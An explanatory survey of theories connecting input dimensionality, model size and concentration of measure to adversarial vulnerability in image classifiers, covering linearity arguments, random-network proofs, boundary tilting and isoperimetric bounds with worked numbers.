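# Theories linking dimensionality to adversarial vulnerability, and what they predict for larger models

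## What adversarial examples are and which dimensions the theories count

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered every value in the image by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

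Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the phenomenon a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they searched for an approximate one. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied. One of these was AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet, which is a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper shows a row of unrelated pictures that AlexNet labels "ostrich" after the changes. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also credits Biggio and colleagues with demonstrating the phenomenon in 2013.

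Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero with deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise of size 1 per pixel made the digits hard for people to read, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and any theory of adversarial examples has to explain why almost every image has such damaging directions.

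### Three meanings of "wrong answer"

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three standards that the literature uses to judge whether an answer is wrong. Here h is the classifier, c is the true labelling, x is the original input and x′ is the changed one.

- Change of prediction: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model answers differently from before, whether or not it was right before.
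- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about the changed input as that input now stands.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model fails to recover the true label of the original input.

The three definitions agree when the model classifies the original input correctly, h(x) = c(x), and the small change does not alter the true label, c(x′) = c(x). The second condition alone is enough for the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions to agree.

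The definitions can give very different measures of robustness when changing an input can also change its correct label. Diochnos and colleagues showed this using random strings of bits as inputs and rules that output 1 only if every bit on a given list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 100. An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, so the rule looks very robust by the change-of-prediction standard. But the attacker needs at most six flips to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong, because they can switch on the 5 bits in the true rule while keeping the learned rule's output at 0.

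The definitions also give different results for a perfect classifier. If h and c are the same function, there is no error region to reach, so the classifier's robustness is unlimited under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, it can still have adversarial examples near points where the true label changes. A proof that assumes a non-empty error region does not apply to a model that makes no errors.

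Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the three definitions nearly agree for image experiments, because accurate classifiers and tiny perturbations come close to meeting both conditions. Benchmarks in effect use the corrupted-instance definition, because the test set supplies a label for each original image and nobody relabels the perturbed ones.

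### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, as measured by a specified norm, which is a rule for measuring size. Let δ be the list of changes to the input's d values. The l∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²). Mean squared error is the squared l2 norm divided by d, and Szegedy and colleagues reported its square root as a per-pixel figure.

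These measures respond differently to image size. The most common budget for small colour images allows each value to move by 8/255, which is 8 grey levels out of 255. If every value moves by the full amount, the l2 norm is (8/255) × √d:

| | 32 by 32 colour image | 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| l∞ budget | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| Largest l2 change this permits | about 1.7 | about 12.2 |
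| Largest mean squared error | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| l2 distance from all black to all white (√d) | about 55 | about 388 |

The same per-pixel limit therefore allows an l2 change seven times as long on the larger image. If the l2 budget stayed at 1.7, an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each value in the larger image by only about one grey level. Raising the resolution while keeping the l2 budget fixed thus makes the attacker's job harder.

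Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, propose scaling the perturbation budget for the l_p norm, the p-th root of Σ|δᵢ|^p, as ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p), with ε_∞ constant. This keeps the ratio of image to perturbation steady on average as d grows, so it is a plausible approximation of a fixed threshold of human perception, though no norm matches human perception exactly. When a theorem calls an l2 perturbation "small", its budget should likewise be judged relative to d. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a budget of 10, which comes to about 7 grey levels per value on an image with 150,528 values and 46 on an image with 3,072.

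### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss, the network's training error on one input. The gradient shows which way to push each pixel to increase the error. The panda came from the fast gradient sign method, the version that needs the least computation, which takes a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget.

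Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Old perturbations become less effective as the parameters change, so the procedure computes new ones throughout training.

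Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with the one-step attack on MNIST, reducing the error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. With PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The method also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with the best conventionally trained ones and found average losses of 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The gap narrows to between 4 and 14 points when the models compared have exactly the same architecture.

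A transfer attack needs no access to the target, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and applies it unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on separate halves of MNIST and tested perturbations computed on one network against the other. At their original strength, the perturbations caused errors on 5.9% of images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, they caused errors on 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The two networks therefore shared a good part of their weaknesses, even though they were trained on different images.

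Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured transfer between two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, one trained conventionally and one trained for robustness. PGD succeeded on every image when aimed directly at the conventional copy, but the same perturbations fooled the robust copy only 0.4% of the time. Perturbations made against the robust copy fooled the conventional one 5.6% of the time. Direct PGD still succeeded against the robust copy on 32.2% of images, so a low transfer rate is weak evidence that a model is safe. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues likewise kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks, well above its accuracy under white-box attacks.

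The usual measure of adversarial robustness is robust accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define its true value as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can check this directly, because a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8 grey levels either way has up to 17^3,072 permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count an image as robust if all of them fail. The attacks will miss some adversarial versions, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

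A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tested one small network on CIFAR-10 and found that its robust accuracy fell as PGD took more steps. Some defences only hide the gradient that an attack would follow, which is called gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how the scores of many models thought to be reliable dropped once evaluators switched to AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and invite attacks tailored to individual defences where AutoAttack seems to overstate robustness. Weak attacks can also distort comparisons between model sizes, since a larger model may look more robust only because the same attack, with the same number of steps,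 works less well on it.

A lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation requires a proof. One method uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. If the constant is small, no small perturbation can change the output much. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant for each layer of AlexNet, and the product of their bounds, which is a bound for the whole network, is close to 800,000. A bound this large guarantees almost no robustness, although the network may be less sensitive than the bound allows.

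### Six quantities that can grow

"Larger" can refer to at least six different numbers, and the theories do not agree on which one matters.

- Input dimension, d, is the number of values in an input. It drives the linearity explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which tiny changes add up across many inputs, and the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues and of Diochnos and colleagues, which rest on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional points to lie close to every set of substantial probability.
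- Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which real data vary, about 20 for photographs of one kind of object. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) blames the codimension, which is d minus this number. Salvatore and colleagues compare it with the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to one class.
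- Hidden width is the number of values that a layer inside the network passes on. It matters under superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes as the cause of the vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model of width 4,096 that chooses among more than 128,000 tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.
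- Parameter count, p, is the number of adjustable values in the whole network. It appears in the law of robustness that Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved: under certain assumptions, a model that fits noisy training data very closely has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p). *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law in this form and relaxes its assumptions.
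- The number of training examples, n, is in the same formula, where more examples make a smooth fit harder for a model of fixed size. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) more examples help: in a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, one example can suffice for ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy takes many more.
- The number of possible outputs is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 or so for a single token from a typical language model, and it multiplies with each further token. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, traces vulnerability to the mismatch between the dimensions an attacker controls and those of the output.

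Another theory attributes adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features in the training data, so it doesn't use any of the six numbers. Non-robust features are patterns that predict the label on normal data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

These quantities can change independently. Enlarging images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 multiplies the number of pixel values by 49 but need not change the number of classes or training examples. If d in the law of robustness is the number of pixel values, this raises the minimum Lipschitz constant sevenfold when n and p are fixed. The minimum may hardly change if d can instead be something closer to the intrinsic dimension, as Bubeck and Sellke hope. Developers who build a bigger model usually increase p, n and the hidden width together. In the formula, increasing p lowers the minimum, while increasing n raises it.

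## Small changes that add up across many inputs (the linearity explanation)

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w · x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and the sign of the score decides the class. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε, and who wants to raise the score, should raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, the most it can, and the total shift is

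w · δ = ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have average size m, the shift equals εmd. The limit on each pixel stays the same as d grows, but the shift keeps growing.

A shift of a given size only matters relative to the scores that the classifier normally produces. Suppose that every weight is either +m or −m and that the input values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The terms of w · x then have mixed signs and largely cancel, which leaves the score with a standard deviation of m√d. The attacker's terms all have the same sign and do not cancel. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the shift is

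εmd / (m√d) = ε√d

With a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 1.7 for a 32 by 32 colour image (d = 3,072) and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 one (d = 150,528). If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.7 changes the class of about 92% of inputs, and one of 12.2 changes practically all of them. Real pixel values vary less than the example assumes. Their standard deviation is roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes both shifts five times as large.

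Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, and its gradient there corresponds to the weights of a linear model. Replacing the weights w in the formula above with this gradient gives the fast gradient sign method.

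The success of this one-step attack supports the linearity explanation, since a single straight step should work badly on a strongly curved function. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised one network's error rate to 87%, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image along the attack direction, the network's ten class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

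Linearity would also explain why attacks transfer between models. The best direction, sign(w), is the same for every input, and two models that learn similar weights will share it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial images made for a deep network. When a shallow, nearly linear classifier also misclassified an image, it assigned the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, did so in 54.3% of such cases. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, though not all of it.

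### Why random noise does less damage

Random noise of the same l2 length moves each value by +ε or −ε at random, so its effects on the score mostly cancel. The typical shift is εm√d instead of εmd, which is smaller by a factor of √d.

| With a budget of 8/255 per value | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shift, in standard deviations of the score | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| Typical shift from random noise | 0.03 | 0.03 |
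| Worst case divided by random (√d) | 55 | 388 |

Training with random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST images with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel and then attacked it with the one-step method. The error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. This is about the same as after ordinary training and far higher than after adversarial training.

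Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, made the contrast precise. Take an input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r, where r is at least ε. The probability that the noise carries the input across the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2)

For d = 3,072 and noise up to ten times as long as the shortest attack, that is about one in ten million.

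They then measured both kinds of change on real networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network to tell each pair of classes apart and attacked every test image. In the median pair, about 90% of the images had an adversarial version. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images. At least one perturbation changed the label for 2.6% of the images when the perturbations were up to five times as long as the successful attack, and for 41% when they were up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, where d is 49 times as large, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack changed the label for only 2.5% of vulnerable images with one standard network and 1.4% with another.

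The drop in success rate from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet fits the theory, but the rates are much too high for a flat boundary. By the formula, 2,000 tries at ten times the length should succeed on at most one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. Either the boundaries of real networks curve substantially over such distances, or the attacks failed to find shorter perturbations that cross them.

Sutton and colleagues also found that the contrast between random and adversarial perturbations depends on a gap between the classes. If the two classes in their model touch, random noise of fixed length flips a roughly constant share of inputs in any dimension. If a fixed gap separates them, that share shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. A test with random noise can therefore show that typical images are not right at the boundary, but it can easily miss a boundary only slightly further away.

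### Gradient size before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the typical weight m shrinks as inputs get larger, so the shift εmd grows more slowly than d. Engineers start training from random weights, with variance inversely proportional to the neuron's number of inputs, to keep signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. A neuron with d inputs then has weights of about 1/√d, and the shift grows as ε√d. This agrees with the calculation that measures the shift relative to the normal spread of the score.

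Their theorem extends the result to deep networks. To a first approximation, an attack with an l_p budget of ε_p raises the loss by ε_p‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An l∞ attack thus depends on the l1 norm of the gradient, and an l2 attack on its l2 norm. The theorem gives the size of these norms at initialisation, before any training:

‖∇ₓL‖_q ∝ d^(1/q − 1/2)

If the attacker's budget scales as d^(1/p), which keeps the change per pixel constant, the increase in loss is proportional to d^(1/p + 1/q − 1/2) = √d, because 1/p + 1/q = 1. The growth is the same whichever p-norm is used to measure the budget.

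The proof covers layered networks of ReLUs, including convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. It assumes that:

- each ReLU sets half of its inputs to zero, independently of the weights;
- the weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- every input value reaches the output through the same mix of layer sizes, which is nearly true of convolutional networks except at the edges of the image.

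Residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which some connections skip layers, do not meet these assumptions, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected the same principles to apply to them.

Under these conditions, the l2 norm of the gradient depends on neither d nor the architecture. Wider layers create more paths from input to output, but their initial weights are smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. The gradient on each pixel shrinks as 1/√d, but it would have to shrink as 1/d for robustness to stay constant. When images grow from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224, the gradient per pixel falls sevenfold, but it would need to fall 49-fold. Starting with much smaller weights does not solve the problem, because the signal shrinks toward zero in a deep network and training fails.

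### Proofs for networks with random weights

A large gradient at one point does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the gradient might change before the attacker reaches the boundary. Four papers ruled out such a change for networks with random weights. In their setting, the input has length √d, and the output and gradient both have size about 1. If the gradient stays nearly the same along the step, a step of length about 1 flips the sign of the output. That length is of order ‖x‖/√d, which, ignoring constants, is 1.8% of the input's length for d = 3,072 and 0.26% for d = 150,528.

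*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved this up to logarithmic factors for networks that narrow sharply from layer to layer. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that wide two-layer networks have the same weakness and that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to deeper networks with less restrictive widths, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width.

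| | Depth | Width | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number of layers | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | ReLU |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also more than about d log² d | Smooth or ReLU |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number of layers | Narrowest layer larger than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU |
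| Montanari and Wu | Two or more layers | Growing with d, no upper limit | Nearly any continuous response |

Bubeck and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues prove their results by showing that the network is almost linear around the input. For smooth neurons, Bubeck and colleagues found that moving a distance of 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d of its length, up to logarithmic factors. Montanari and Wu's proof requires near-linearity only along the direction in which the attacker moves.

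Depth does eventually matter. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random network with at least d³ layers, each very wide, gives almost the same output for every input of a given length, so it has no adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10 images, d³ is about 29 billion layers, so this exception has no practical use. How sensitivity declines between a fixed depth and d³ layers is an open question.

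These theorems hold for any input chosen before the weights, so they require no assumption about the data. Daniely and Schacham considered this an advantage. They reasoned that people recognise images without being fooled in this way, so a robust classifier must exist, and we should look for the cause of the weakness in the networks. But the theorems describe random networks, which have not yet learned to give correct answers, so the theorems use the change-of-prediction definition.

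### Attacks on part of the input

If an attack works by adding up many small contributions, as the linear account holds, an attacker who controls only some of the input values should need a larger perturbation budget, by an amount that the formula specifies. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested this on trained MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks by restricting PGD to randomly chosen parts of the input.

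For a linear classifier, the shortest attack has length |w · x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where b is a constant added to the score. When the attacker controls a random fraction f of the values, only the weights on those values count. The sum of |wᵢ|^q falls to about f times its full value, so ‖w‖_q falls by a factor of f^(1/q). The success rate should then depend on the budget and the fraction only through the product

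ε · f^(1/q)

When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the budget this way, the measured success curves for different fractions matched almost exactly. An attacker who controls a tenth of the pixels needs ten times the per-pixel budget under the l∞ norm, but only about 3.2 times the total length under the l2 norm. In the ImageNet tests, success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. The rule holds only partly for l1 budgets, because an attacker does best by putting the whole budget into the few most sensitive pixels, and a random selection may leave those out.

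Random noise is close to the extreme case of this rule, in which the attacker is confined to a single random direction. In that case f = 1/d, so the attacker needs an l2 budget √d times as large, the same factor derived earlier.

These experiments are the best evidence here that small contributions add up in trained networks roughly as they do in a linear model. They are weaker evidence about larger inputs, because each experiment kept the network and its input size fixed. A network trained on larger images will have different weights, and the effect of resolution depends on how the weights differ.

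### Objections

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w · x also grows in proportion to d, just as the attacker's shift does, if pixels and weights keep the same distributions as the image gets larger. The ratio between the two then stays constant. In the earlier calculation, the score grew only as √d because pixel values were assumed to be independent, so their effects cancelled. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, and training selects weights whose contributions add up on real images. Whether vulnerability rises with resolution depends on whether the score grows more like √d or more like d.

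Tanay and Griffin's description fit a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s better. They enlarged the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied d by 51, and added a little noise. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test images took an l2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. But when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, the vulnerability of convolutional networks did grow with √d after ordinary training.

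Tanay and Griffin also built a high-dimensional linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and to weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and the classifier must also give weight to something other than the difference that people see.

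Their alternative explanation is boundary tilting. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a boundary can tilt along a direction of low variation without misclassifying any of the data. Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always close to zero. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify this data equally well. With the first score, every point is at distance 1 from the boundary. With the second, the distance is only about 0.1, because an attacker can also change x₂, which has ten times as much effect on the score as x₁.

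Tanay and Griffin proved that in the linear case the strength of adversarial examples depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. In their experiments, a strong penalty on large weights kept this angle small. With a weak penalty, the classifier overfitted the training data by tilting to a larger angle, and small perturbations could fool it.

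Tilting can happen in two dimensions, so high dimension is not necessary for adversarial examples either. The two explanations are still compatible, because both require ‖w‖₁ to be large compared with the scores on real data, and tilting is one way training could make it so. Tilting also helps explain why the perturbations that fool linear digit classifiers are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. The linear account does not explain this difference.

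It is also unclear whether trained networks resemble random ones. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to separate odd from even digits and, for most images, found adversarial examples within a few units of the original, which had length 28. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and found that the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable each one was. They limited perturbations in that experiment to 0.5% of the pixel range, little more than one grey level, so the result supports the linear approximation over much shorter distances than the usual 8/255. The approximation is less reliable for networks trained against the one-step attack. Bubeck and colleagues note that these networks resist a single gradient step but still fail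 against several smaller ones.

Training can also change the gradient directly. For a linear classifier, the worst-case attack subtracts exactly ε‖w‖₁ from the margin by which the classifier gets an input right, so adversarial training favors weights with a smaller l1 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for deep networks and small perturbations, training on a mixture of clean and attacked images approximately equals adding a penalty on the gradient. When they instead continued ordinary training after the training loss had reached its minimum, accuracy on new images still improved slightly, but the gradients grew considerably.

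Goodfellow and colleagues thought the weakness might be avoidable. A linear model cannot keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, but a network with a hidden layer can, if it has enough neurons. Linearity explains why ordinary training tends to produce vulnerable networks, but leaves open whether another method could find a robust one.

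### Predictions for more pixels and more parameters

The theory predicts that vulnerability grows with √d when the change per pixel is fixed, so a 224 by 224 image is seven times as vulnerable as a 32 by 32 one. When the l2 budget is fixed, it predicts that vulnerability doesn't depend on d. Both predictions assume that the gradient keeps its initial scaling and that typical scores stay the same size. If training makes the scores grow in proportion to d, as in Tanay and Griffin's digit experiment, extra pixels don't affect vulnerability even when the change per pixel is fixed.

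The number of parameters has no direct effect. At initialisation the size of the gradient does not depend on the width or depth of the network, and Montanari and Wu's theorem applies however wide the layers are. A larger model that takes the same inputs should therefore be about as vulnerable as a smaller one, unless its size changes what training does to the gradient or the scores. Size may have this effect under adversarial training, where the network has to fit a more complicated function. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer for adversarial training, and the larger network became somewhat resistant to the one-step attack.

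## Concentration of measure and the theorems that hold for any classifier

The proofs for random networks put conditions on the network and not on the data. Other theorems instead make assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, and hold for every classifier, whatever its architecture, size or training. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial probability. If a model's errors form such a set, then nearly every input is close to one that the model gets wrong.

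### The Gaussian case

Suppose each input consists of d independent values that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A classifier errs exactly when the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. Half of all inputs have a first value above 0, so an attacker can turn any of these into an error by adding at most 2.33 to it. The other values don't affect whether the classifier errs, so the change needed is the same in 3 dimensions as in 150,528.

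A typical input, however, has a length of about √d, because its squared length is a sum of d terms that average 1. That is about 1.7 for d = 3, 55 for d = 3,072 and 388 for d = 150,528. A change of 2.33 is therefore longer than a typical input when d = 3, but only 0.6% of its length when d = 150,528.

Moving the errors somewhere else cannot improve on this. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, concerns sets of equal probability. Among these, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest points near it. If errors have probability m, the share of inputs within distance t of an error is therefore at least

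Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + t)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve value falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With m = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(m) is −2.33, so t = 2.33 gives Φ(0), or one half.

| Error rate | Half of inputs within | 99% of inputs within | First distance as a share of input length, d = 3,072 | The same, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.42 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
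| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 7.08 | 8.6% | 1.2% |

Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance. To keep half of the inputs more than a tenth of their own length away from any error, a classifier would need an error rate below about 1.5 in 100 million at d = 3,072 and about 10⁻³²⁹ at d = 150,528. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a larger model can raise this limit only by making fewer errors.

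The formula gives the best robustness any classifier can reach, and real classifiers may be far less robust. It is therefore consistent with the finding that adversarial training makes networks more robust but less accurate on unperturbed images.

### Noise around a single image

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the inequality to real image classifiers. Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the paper adds Gaussian noise to them. If noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of an image and the model mislabels a share m of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(m) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and m = 1%, that distance is 0.23, while the noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5.

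This guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the clean image at their centre. For the clean image, the same formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors PGD could find on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the two distances were close for most images. For example, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The copies were about 31 from the original. A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" at 0.25, and PGD found one at 0.19. An attack free to choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

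The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the prediction: its errors were further away than a flat boundary implies. On the noisy copies, all five models tested were already close to the theoretical limit. Adversarial training had increased the distance from these copies to errors mainly by reducing the number of errors in noise.

Sutton and colleagues found errors from random noise far more often than a flat boundary would produce, which seems to conflict with these results. Both findings can hold because a small difference in distance makes a huge difference in probability. At d = 3,072, a flat boundary produces one error in 2,000 tries when the noise is about 17 times as long as the shortest attack. That is less than twice the length at which Sutton and colleagues often found one. Assuming a flat boundary can therefore predict the distance to an error fairly well but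 be badly wrong about how often noise will cause one.

### The concentration function

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument beyond Gaussian data. They describe a distribution by its concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that can lie more than a distance b from a set of probability at least one half. In the Gaussian case, α(b) = 1 − Φ(b), which is 1% at b = 2.33.

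Their theorem says that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Call an input safe if it is more than b away from every error, and suppose that at least half of the inputs are safe.
2. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of the inputs then lie within b of a safe one.
3. The errors have a larger share than α(b), so at least one of them lies within b of a safe input. That contradicts step 1, so fewer than half of the inputs are safe.

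The set of inputs within b of an error has probability above one half, so the definition also applies to this set. Enlarging it by a second distance b₂ leaves out inputs with probability at most α(b₂). For Gaussian data and a 1% error rate, the first distance is 2.33 and the two distances add up to 4.65, as in the table.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, replaced the starting value of one half with any error rate m. They defined h(m, b) as the smallest share of inputs that can lie within distance b of a set with probability m. If a classifier has error rate m, an attacker who can move each input by up to b can cause errors on at least a share h(m, b) of inputs. In the Gaussian case, h(m, b) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + b).

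The theorem is only useful if α(b) falls quickly. Mahloujifar and colleagues concentrate on normal Lévy families, in which

α(b) ≤ k₁ exp(−k₂b²d)

for constants k₁ and k₂, on a scale where typical inputs are about 1 apart. With a fixed error rate, a change of order 1/√d is then enough to reach nearly every input. The error rate may even shrink as d grows, and the necessary change still tends to zero unless the error rate falls exponentially. Evenly spread points on a sphere, in a ball or in a cube form normal Lévy families, and so do random permutations.

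Another example is any input made of d independent values, with distance measured by how many of them the attacker replaces. If errors have probability m, an attacker who can replace b values can reach an error from at least a share 1 − exp(−b²/d)/m of inputs. With a 1% error rate, 169 replacements are enough for 99% of inputs when d is 3,072 (5.5% of the values), and 1,178 are enough when d is 150,528 (0.8%). However, the bound assumes that the attacker can change each value to any other and that the values are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

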